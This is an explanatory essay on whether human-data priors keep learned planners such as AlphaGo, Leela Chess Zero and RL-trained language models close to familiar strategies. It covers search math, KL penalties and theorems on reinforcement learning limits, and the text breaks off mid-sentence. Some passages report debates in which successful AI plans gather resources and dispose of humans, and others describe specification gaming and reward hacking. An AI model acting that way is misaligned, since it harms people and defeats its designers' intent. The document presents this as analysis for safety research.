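# Do human-data priors keep learned planners near familiar strategies?

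## What the question means and why it is asked

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves to consider from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned which moves to consider by playing against itself. Both programs look ahead before they move, so both are *learned planners*, meaning trained systems that compare possible courses of action before choosing one.

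Like AlphaGo, language models that reason in writing before they answer are learned planners. Their first guesses come from a vast amount of human text, and developers then train them further by rewarding good answers. The question is whether starting from human text keeps their solutions close to what people already do, or whether the later training gradually moves them away from it. The answer affects how well people can anticipate what a capable system will come up with, and it bears on a long-running argument about whether powerful AI would be dangerous by default.

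### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the set of probabilities a system gives to each possible next move, word or action. In some Go position, a policy might put 40% on one move, 25% on another, and small probabilities on the rest. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a system gives to its options before search or reward training has tested them. A *human-data prior* is one the system learned by predicting or imitating what people did or wrote. A *value estimate* is a forecast of how well a position or a partial plan will turn out. The prior and the value estimate can differ. A move may have a low prior probability because people seldom play it and still lead to a winning position, but the planner will discover this only if it examines the move.

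*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. In *self-play*, a system plays against copies of itself, so the supply of games does not depend on people. Much of the RL that developers apply to language models uses *verifiable rewards*, which come from tasks, mostly in mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. The program usually does not check how the model reached the answer. The *base model* is the model that a given round of RL starts from. Often it has only learned to predict text, but some base models have also trained on another model's written reasoning, so their prior is no longer purely human.

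To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers mostly use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and equals zero when the two are the same. For a new policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Suppose a reference policy picks option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, and after training the new policy picks each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the reference policy had picked B 0.1% of the time, the same even split would give 2.76. If it had never picked B, the divergence would be infinite. The divergence also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them in the first case gives 0.37.

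Developers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, equal to the divergence times a coefficient they choose. Suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing. Going from 10% B to an even split raises the expected reward by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, well below the gain. With a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 0.51, which exceeds the gain, so the policy does better by staying where it was or making a smaller move. *KL relaxation* means lowering or removing this penalty, and it is the most direct way to let a model move further from its human-trained starting point.

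Another measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will usually fail it at k = 1, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent tries and a better than 99% chance over 500. This matters for deciding whether training has taught a model something new or only made it more reliable. A model's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. For a language model, that normally includes every string of words, so knowing that an output was in the support is almost uninformative. *Practical support*, the set of outputs a model produces within a feasible number of samples, is more useful, although it depends on how many samples are feasible.

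### Three meanings of "familiar"

When people ask whether a system stays near familiar strategies, they may mean strategies that are likely under the base model, strategies that human experts recognise (they can identify them or follow why they work), or strategies that people find acceptable. These properties often occur together in daily life, which is probably why people switch between them in discussion, but each can occur without the others.

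A model that learned from people can assign high probability to something no person would do. Image classifiers, for example, learn from labels that people attached to pictures, but static added to a photograph of a gorilla can lead a classifier to label it a school bus, which no human labeller taught it to do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, recalled this example in a December 2025 talk on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be. Text models can likewise produce things no person would. Their training data include server logs, legal boilerplate, invented languages and stories about aliens, and a base model can combine these in ways that no single writer ever has.

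Conversely, experts may immediately recognise a solution that a base model would almost never produce. Suppose a proof has ten standard steps and the model has a 10% chance of choosing the right step each time. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. Training that raises the chance per step to 95% raises the success rate to about 60%. The whole proof is now within the model's practical support, having been far outside it before, yet a mathematician would find every step familiar. Whether the result counts as new depends partly on whether we compare steps or whole solutions, and much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning is about that choice.

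Whether a strategy is acceptable is also a separate question from whether it is familiar. Programmers know how to write code that recognises a test and returns the expected result. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, as American regulators made public in 2015. An AI system that does the equivalent engages in *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, which means earning the stated reward in a way the designer did not intend. An unfamiliar strategy can also be harmless, such as a winning Go move that baffles every professional.

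A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If training raises the frequency of an unwelcome act from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the divergence on that choice is only 0.014, far below the 0.51 for the harmless-looking shift to an even split. A human-data prior includes human misconduct, and a very small shift from the prior can be enough to make that misconduct much more frequent.

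### A dispute about random plans

Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument Rob Bensinger made in April 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. Bensinger uses "plan" for a sequence of actions, including thoughts and written outputs. He considers choosing a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language and would achieve some feat well beyond present human ability, such as building a fast software emulation of a human brain. Each plan's chance of being chosen depends on its length. Bensinger expects that carrying out the chosen plan would almost certainly end in human extinction.

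According to this argument, a feat that hard takes so much knowledge and technical power that whoever can perform it can do many other dangerous things. Plans for almost any goal also succeed more often if they include steps to gather resources and remove possible threats, which the field calls convergent instrumental strategies. People are a resource, since they and their food, water and air consist of usable matter, and also a threat, since they might build a rival system. So the plans that work would tend to involve disposing of people, even though nobody put malice into the plans. Bensinger thinks this sounds odd only because nearly all the impressive plans anyone has seen came from humans, whose values, styles of thought and abilities overlap heavily.

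The human-data prior bears on that last remark. A blind draw is a thought experiment, and no laboratory trains a system that way. Bensinger must therefore also claim that current machine learning is heading toward systems whose plans are, in the ways that matter, more like blind draws than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Bensinger concedes in a note that neither comparison fits real systems very well. Bensinger does not think training on human text avoids the problem, because a system can predict people without being like a person, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud, and the most effective way to imitate humans at a very high level may be an unfamiliar kind of optimisation that happens to be good at imitation. Bensinger was unsure whether GPT-type systems would ever reach that level.

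Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected to this further claim, mainly over its use of the word "random". Any process that produces plans, whether a neural network, a committee or a human being, can be described as drawing at random from some distribution, so the description is uninformative until someone specifies the distribution. To reach the alarming conclusion, Bensinger would have to say what prior real training produces and how it differs from the prior that human learning produces. Pope thought the argument had simply assumed a pessimistic prior. The argument is also hard to square with human beings, whose plans do not look like blind draws even though they come from two layers of search, evolution and individual learning.

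Pope also argued that training on human data gives networks at least somewhat human-like *inductive biases*, the tendencies that determine which pattern a learner settles on when many fit its data. In Pope's view, the overall training process also resembles how brains learn, which is mostly by prediction with some reinforcement. When asked to argue the case at length, Pope expected to find evidence on both sides, with a small or moderate advantage for the view that artificial and biological networks converge, and unclear implications for safety.

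Part of the exchange then turned to stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Some participants held that its results resemble those of restarting a network at random until one happens to fit the data, while others stressed its strong bias toward simple solutions. One participant pointed out that these positions are compatible, because a random draw can also be biased toward simplicity. Neither position does much to settle the main issue, because Bensinger's thought experiment involves a bias toward short plans, which differs from a bias toward simple networks.

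A more damaging reply was that Pope had asked for too much in wanting a detailed account of how human and machine priors differ. If most successful plans are lethal, and human plans avoid this because of peculiarities of human biology and culture, then an arbitrary departure from the human prior would probably lose that protection. Pope answered that humans also differ from one another, and that people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated still have human values despite their markedly different brain architecture. The other side granted that human data offered some hope but put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to rely on it.

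Neither side had numbers for how rare harmless plans are or how strongly a prior would favor them. If, for illustration, one successful plan in a million is harmless, a prior that made each harmless plan a thousand times likelier relative to each harmful one would still leave the odds at about a thousand to one against a harmless plan. A prior that made each a million times likelier would make the odds about even. "Somewhat human-like" could mean either. If harmless plans are common among the successful ones, which Bensinger denies but does not measure, a weak tilt toward human-like plans would be enough. The rejoinder that any difference suffices therefore depends on the claim that safe plans are rare.

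In the same exchange, one participant argued that language models are not alien, because they are distillations of human thought and their internal representations are much like those of the brain's language areas. A critic replied with AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its observations as well as any computable method could. AIXI would also learn by trying to predict the data people learn from, yet nobody would infer that it thinks like a person. It might well contain accurate models of people, but those models need not select its plans. The first participant accepted a version of this point, agreeing that two such agents could share an identical picture of the world but have different reward functions and end up trying to kill each other. The participant still maintained that human text contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so a model trained on it may absorb some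 of those too.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* considers the gap between a model's output and its mechanism through a thought experiment in which aliens train a language model on their own civilisation's internet. Would that model think like the aliens, or would it predict their words in much the same way that existing models predict ours? If the latter, a model's ability to talk like a human reveals little about how it does so.

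Developers have since described their own products in terms closer to Pope's. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory the company published in 2026, holds that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that developers do not have to work to instil it. According to the theory, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and the assistant that users meet is one of them. Because these include fictional characters as well as real people, "human-like" behaviour here means behaviour that humans could have written, which is not necessarily how a decent person would act. An account of the assistant's character also does not by itself explain the solutions it finds under heavy optimisation.

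The amount of optimisation may matter more than anything in the 2023 exchange. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that in practice an AI's impressive feats can come only from imitating people or from searching for actions that bring about a wanted outcome. He says that only imitation makes an AI mild by default.

### Human-like motives and human-like strategies

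Carlsmith helps separate what a system wants from how it pursues it, two questions that the dispute tends to conflate. Carlsmith sees some reason to expect human influence on what systems want. Natural selection could not aim human desires directly at reproductive fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from text, so these concepts are at least available to shape what later training produces. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that future systems will have strange motives, but denies that strangeness alone would lead to disaster. In the essay behind the talk, Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI could behave exactly as an honest one would in every situation it actually meets.

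Human-like motives do not guarantee human-like strategies. The classic argument for AI risk, which Carlsmith reports without endorsing, implies that even a system with ideal human virtues would find a way to take over the world without breaking any of its rules, because a wide enough search turns up routes that the rules don't cover. An audience member at the talk raised the same worry about people. Humans are nearly identical animals who agree on ordinary cases, the questioner said, but when they search very hard for the best possible option they arrive at weird ones, and may disagree about whether the result is wonderful or catastrophic. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry, and compared two tasks for an image system. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph requires only a rough match with the human concept, but any mismatch can distort a search for the most cat-like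 image possible.

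## How a prior steers a search

In a typical Go position a player has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used one network to propose moves worth examining and another to judge positions without playing them out to the end. AlphaGo combined the two in a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The prior enters this calculation at a single place, which makes its influence unusually easy to follow.

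### One simulation at a time

The search builds a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. For every move in the tree, the program stores its prior, the number of times the search has visited it, and the average value of the positions reached through it. The program runs many simulations, each in four steps.

In the *select* step, the program starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. In the *expand* step, it adds this position to the tree and records a prior for each legal move there. In the *evaluate* step, it estimates who is winning, and this estimate is called the value. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gets the priors and the value from one network in one pass. The original AlphaGo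 mixed its value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a simpler policy played to the end. In the *update* step, the program carries the new value back along the path, adds one visit to each move on it, and recalculates the moves' average values. It reverses the value's sign at every turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits at the root, though in self-play it sometimes picks a move at random, in proportion to visits. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each self-play move, running 1,600 simulations.

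The score in the select step is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far for move $a$, $P(a)$ is its prior, $n(a)$ is its number of visits, and $N$ is the number of visits to all the moves available in that position. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the program favours exploration. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior, falls each time the search visits the move, and rises slowly as the search visits other moves.

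### A worked example

Suppose values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and $c$ is 1. A favoured move has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0.5. An unusual move has a prior of 0.0001 but is better, with a value of 0.6. (DeepMind estimated the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol at about one in 10,000.) The remaining moves are poor and receive few visits.

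How soon the search first tries the unusual move depends on the value the program gives to untried moves. If that value is 0, the unusual move's score is $0.0001\sqrt{N}$, and the favoured move's score is 0.5 plus a bonus that soon becomes negligible. The search then first tries the unusual move when $\sqrt{N}$ reaches about 5,000, which takes about 25 million simulations. If untried moves start at 0.5, the two moves have equal values and only their bonuses differ. The unusual move's bonus, $0.0001\sqrt{N}$, exceeds the favoured move's, $0.5\sqrt{N}/(1+n)$, once the favoured move has about 5,000 visits. If the unusual move's prior were 0.1, the search would try it much sooner in both cases.

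| Prior of the unusual move | First visit if untried moves start at 0 | First visit if untried moves start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | after about 25 million simulations | after about 5,000 |
| 0.1 | after about 35 | after about 5 |

AlphaGo Zero gave untried moves a starting value of 0, which meant an even game because its values ran from −1 to +1. This matches the right-hand column only because the position in this example is even. If the favoured move won 80% of the time, its value on this scale would be 0.6, and the search would not try the unusual move until after about 36 million simulations. In a losing position, untried moves start with a higher value than the favoured one, so the search spreads out quickly.

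Even 5,000 simulations is more than the 1,600 AlphaGo Zero used. With 1,600, a move in the example needs a prior of about 0.0003 to get a single visit under the more generous convention, and about 0.013 under the other.

Once the search visits the unusual move, the prior soon stops mattering. The first visit returns a value of 0.6, while the favoured move's score is about 0.51, so the next simulation and thousands after it also go to the unusual move. After about 10,000 simulations in total, the unusual move has more visits than the favoured move, and the program plays it. Unless the designer adds something like a KL penalty to keep the search near the prior, a low prior only delays a good move, though the delay can easily exceed the simulation budget.

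Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) measured this effect in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a study of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that learned from self-play and uses the same kind of search. They collected 8,648 puzzles, each with one clearly winning move, on which the network's own first choice was wrong. When limited to one position, the engine plays that first choice, so it solved none. It found the winning move in 53.7% of the puzzles with 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. The network had given the winning move a median probability of about 0.16, so these were mild cases of neglect, closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

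### Noise during self-play

A program that learns from its own searches has a further problem. If its prior hides a good move, the search never visits the move, and the next network learns from those searches that the move deserves no attention. AlphaGo Zero's developers countered this by adding random noise to the prior at the root of each self-play search:

$$P(a) = 0.75\,p(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a).$$

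Here $p(a)$ is the network's own probability and $\eta$ is a random set of probabilities that add up to one. The program draws $\eta$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. A parameter that low puts most of the probability on a few moves, which differ from one search to the next.

If the noise draw gives the unusual move 0.04, its prior rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, and the search tries it after about 40 simulations instead of 5,000. With 250 legal moves, any given move gets at least that much noise in roughly 3% of searches. This is often enough to matter, since AlphaGo Zero's first training run included 4.9 million games. After each search, training shifts the network's probabilities toward the visit counts. A move that did well after a lucky draw therefore starts with a higher prior next time, while a bad move gets a few visits and then returns to a low prior.

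The noise applies only at the root, so it doesn't directly help a move whose value depends on an equally improbable follow-up two turns later. For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero also chose moves in proportion to their visit counts, which led to more varied positions. Leela's training used a smaller share of noise, 10%, spread more evenly with a parameter of 0.12. It also scored untried moves at the root as certain wins, so the search visited each at least once. In ordinary play, Leela adds no noise, so its search uses the prior that training produced.

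### Why a wrong value is harder to correct

Both the prior and the value estimate can come from human data, but extra search does not correct them in the same way. Suppose the unusual move is really worth 0.6, but the value estimate is 0.4 because it comes from games in which people handled such positions badly. The search tries the move after about 5,000 simulations, records 0.4, and does not try it again until about 4 million. Even then, further visits help only if they reach positions where the network's estimates are more accurate. If every estimate along the line is 0.2 too low, the average will stay 0.2 too low regardless of the number of visits.

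A search can correct a mistaken evaluation by reaching the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. Chess engines score checkmate exactly, so a search soon corrects an error about a position two moves from mate. An error about a slow strategic advantage can persist because the end of the game is too far ahead for the search to reach.

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on 8,648 puzzles. The search usually stopped after 800 or 900 visits, and it found the winning move in all but 49 puzzles. In most of those 49, the value estimate rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search visited it only a few times.

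AlphaGo's prior came from human games, but its value network was trained on self-play. Its developers first tried training the value network on complete human games, but it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so millions of positions contained far fewer independent examples. The developers then generated 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors became 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. They made the change to prevent memorisation, not to remove human bias, and the policy that played those games had itself started from human moves. Still, the value network learned to predict who would win if that policy played on, which could differ from who would win if people did. AlphaGo's search worked best when its prior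 came from the network trained on human moves alone.

### Language models that sample or reason in text

A language model that makes many separate attempts at a problem has a prior but no exploration bonus. Even after the familiar approaches have failed a thousand times, the next attempt is just as likely to use one of them as the first was. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.0001 per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 15% in 1,600 attempts and 39% in 5,000, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000. A checking program can pick out the correct answer if it appears, but can't make it appear sooner. Developers can raise the sampling *temperature*, which evens out the probabilities. This acts somewhat like exploration noise, but it also makes each step of a long solution less reliable.

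Reinforcement learning makes such sampling more like AlphaGo Zero's training. Leela's training shifts the network toward the moves its search visited most, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shifts a language model toward the text of attempts that reached a correct answer. Sandmann and colleagues point out that in both cases the network can learn only from what its prior led it to find. If every attempt at a problem fails, all receive the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. With 64 attempts, a solution that has a probability of 0.0001 per attempt turns up about 0.6% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on language models took so long to work because it needed pretrained models good enough to succeed occasionally. Success on easier problems can also raise the probability of a method that a harder problem needs, so the initial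 prior does not fix what the model can find later in training.

Written reasoning provides some of the benefits of tree search. Within a single attempt, a model can try an approach, detect that it fails, and switch to another. Each word changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so a written record of failure can make an unusual approach more likely. But the model doesn't count visits to each option, and its calculation has no term that grows until a neglected option is tried. It also has to evaluate its own progress, so if training has made it rate a method too low, it may both propose the method rarely and abandon it early.

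### Look-ahead inside a network

The network that produces the prior may do some looking ahead itself, before the search begins. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's policy network without any search. The network alone plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. Each puzzle was paired with a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added or removed, that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Leela then ran on the original puzzle while its internal activity for one square, at one layer, was replaced with the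 activity from the altered board. If the correct move became less likely, that square had held information the network needed.

One of the squares that mattered most was the destination of the third move, counting each player's turn as a move. This is the player's own follow-up after the opponent's reply. Replacing the network's activity at that square in layer 10 was, on average, enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct move to 13%. Among squares outside the group that mattered most, the most influential had less than a third of that effect on the log odds. A simple classifier reading the network's internal activity predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained copy.

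These experiments followed a single line of play in puzzles selected for difficulty, so they did not show whether Leela compares alternatives or how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line, although this varies greatly with the position.

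More detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play the game through reinforcement learning, with no search program or built-in simulator. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity where the agent would later walk and which way it would push each box.

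To check that the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to represent the long route. Edits to the last layer made the agent take the longer path in 98.8% of trials and push a box along the longer route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the plans they could read from the network became more accurate.

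It is less clear whether this counts as comparing plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that the network assigned values to several plans and chose the best, and concluded with low confidence that it did not. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network therefore holds competing routes for a time before settling on one, but it generally settles on the route that connects first, which favours short routes without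 any forecast of reward. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold these routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

Neither Leela nor the Sokoban agents learned from human play, and Jenner and colleagues caution that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. The results do show that a network's first guess can reflect look-ahead as well as habit. Sandmann and colleagues found the two in conflict within the same network in their 8,648 puzzles. They read off the move Leela would choose at each layer, and in every puzzle the winning move was its choice at an intermediate layer but was replaced in later layers. The look-ahead was working much as it does in puzzles Leela solves. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after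 the move it chose.

A sacrifice appeared in 87.3% of the winning lines, but Leela preferred a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. Its last layers shift toward safer play in general. When the researchers altered its internal activity so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved. In ordinary games played without search, the last layer adds about 600 rating points. Leela's caution is thus generally useful, but it sometimes suppresses a better move the network has already found. Leela learned this caution from self-play, so leaving human games out of the training data would not have prevented it.

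## How far reward training can move a model from its starting point, in theory

In AlphaGo Zero's search, a move's prior matters less with every visit. By contrast, reward training with a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's probabilities as a multiplying factor in the policy that perfect training would produce. A short formula gives that policy exactly, but real training falls short of it, mainly because a model can learn from a reward only after producing an output that earns it.

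### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference policy gives to an output $y$, let $r(y)$ be the reward for that output, and let $\beta$ be the coefficient of the KL penalty. Training seeks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward minus penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

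The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums in $J$ combine into one, and substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

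$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005) independently derived related results in control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models later rediscovered much of this work. The formula applies whenever the reward has an upper limit, as it does in any task marked right or wrong.

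Suppose an unusual strategy has a prior probability of 0.0001 and earns a reward of 1, while everything else the model might do earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of the unusual strategy by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Final probability of the unusual strategy | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 69% | 5.7 |
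| 0.05 | about 485 million | 99.998% | 9.2 |

As β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the strategy abruptly goes from one a user would rarely see to almost the only one they would see. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

Raising a strategy's probability from its prior $p$ to 1 requires a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. For a prior of one in 10,000, that is 9.2 *nats*, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. For the ten-step proof that a base model completes once in ten billion tries, it is 23 nats. A strategy a million times rarer requires only two and a half times the divergence, and a modest reduction in β can offset that increase.

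If the reference policy gives a strategy a probability of exactly zero, then with any positive β the ideal policy never uses that strategy, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

### Equal rewards favour the familiar

The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of strategies that earn the same reward. Suppose a model can solve a problem correctly by a standard method with a prior probability of 0.09 or an unusual one with a prior probability of 0.001. A checker that grades only the answer gives both a reward of 1, so the ideal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The standard method remains 90 times as likely as the unusual one, even when β is so small that the model almost never fails.

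If the penalty is removed (β = 0), any mixture of the two correct methods is optimal, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The model starts out using the standard method more often, so it is rewarded for it more often. In a simple model where each option has its own adjustable score and training takes small steps toward higher expected reward, the ratio of standard to unusual solutions rises from 90 to about 2,800 by the time the success rate reaches 99%. The unusual method becomes rarer than before training, even though it is always correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes.

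Relaxing the KL constraint can therefore move a model far from its starting policy while making its solutions more conventional. An unfamiliar strategy usually becomes more likely relative to a familiar one only if it gets more reward, for instance by succeeding more often or by solving problems where the familiar strategy fails.

### Reward acts only on what the model produces

The formula describes only where training should end. At β = 0.05, a strategy with a prior probability of 0.0001 should become nearly certain, but training cannot reinforce it until the model tries it, which takes 10,000 attempts on average.

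Reward training is slow when the model rarely chooses the correct option. Supervised learning avoids this problem because each example includes the correct answer. For a model that converts scores into probabilities with a softmax, the average update that reward training makes to a correct option's score equals the supervised update multiplied by the option's current probability. If that probability is 0.0001, the update is 10,000 times smaller. The update grows relative to the supervised one as the probability rises, but in a model with only two options, reward training still takes about a thousand times as many steps as supervised learning to raise the probability from 0.0001 to one half.

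*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment that trains classifiers to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. One classifier learned from the correct labels. Others guessed a category and received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, the simplest method for learning from such rewards, made no meaningful progress even with many guesses per photograph, while supervised training proceeded normally. GRPO, a method common in language-model training that scores each attempt relative to others at the same prompt, did better but still fell well short of supervised training. The information needed to classify the photographs was the same throughout, so the gap came from the form of the feedback.

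Training can also eliminate rare choices before they can prove useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that reward training tends to eliminate certain improbable tokens (words or parts of words) that would take a model's reasoning in a new direction. Protecting these tokens allowed training to continue for about 3,000 steps and raised test accuracy by 2.66 percentage points over the alternatives.

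### The argument from preserved support

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, stated the sampling limit as a theorem about a model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability. Training starts from the base model. If the policy gives an output zero probability, it never produces that output, so the output contributes nothing to the next update and its probability stays at zero. By induction, the trained model's support contains only outputs that were already in the base model's. Even with unlimited attempts, the trained model therefore cannot solve a problem that the base model could never solve. *On the Limits of RLVR*, a conference abstract that makes the same argument, calls reinforcement learning a "conservative reweighting mechanism".

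The theorem rules out very little in practice. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a language model's support already includes every text. The induction also assumes that an output's probability can change only when that output is sampled. In a neural network, all outputs depend on the same parameters, so a reward for one proof can raise the probability of a different proof that the model has never written.

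Wu and colleagues also extend the argument to practical support, where a threshold, ε, sets how probable an output must be to turn up in training. They argue that an output that starts below the threshold stays there. Such an output will never earn a reward, so it can gain probability only when training takes some away from a wrong answer and spreads it over the alternatives. After $K$ updates of size $\eta$, the probability of an output of $T$ tokens can have grown by at most a factor of $e^{2\eta TK}$. This factor is finite, so the upper bound on the output's final probability, ε times the factor, approaches zero as ε does.

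But in a real training run, ε is roughly one divided by the number of attempts, so it does not shrink toward zero. With an update size of one millionth, 1,000 updates and an output of 10,000 tokens, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The bound then allows an output that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 to end up with any probability from zero to one. Wu and colleagues measured released models and found a few solutions that crossed the threshold, but more that the trained models lost.

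Those losses do not follow from the KL-penalised objective. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so its pass@k cannot be lower than the base model's for any k. When a trained model does lose solutions, the cause must be that training only approximates this policy, for example because sampling is limited or because problems that share parameters interfere with each other.

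It is also hard to show that a solution was out of the base model's reach. If the model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that its chance of success is below about 0.04% per attempt. A solution with a probability of 0.03% would be missed in about 9% of such tests, yet at β = 0.1 the ideal policy would use it 87% of the time. The paper's title seems to have softened along with its claim. Other researchers cite it as *Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin*, but the current version has "May or May Not".

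### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a more useful theorem about how much training is needed when a solution is rare but not impossible. The theorem applies to a simplified language model. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is $N$ tokens long, with $k$ possible tokens at each position. The model describes each candidate token with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and computes a weighted sum of them. A higher sum gives the token a higher probability. Training can change the weights but not the features.

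The theorem also assumes that some set of weights scores the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin $\gamma$, provided all previous tokens are correct. The total size of the weights is fixed at 1, and that of the features is at most 1. A small margin makes the task harder because right and wrong tokens look alike. The theorem therefore concerns a model that could represent the right behaviour but may not be able to learn it.

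Let α be the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, and let ε now stand for the error rate that training should reach. An *outcome reward* tells the model only whether the complete response is correct. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of responses the reward has to check is

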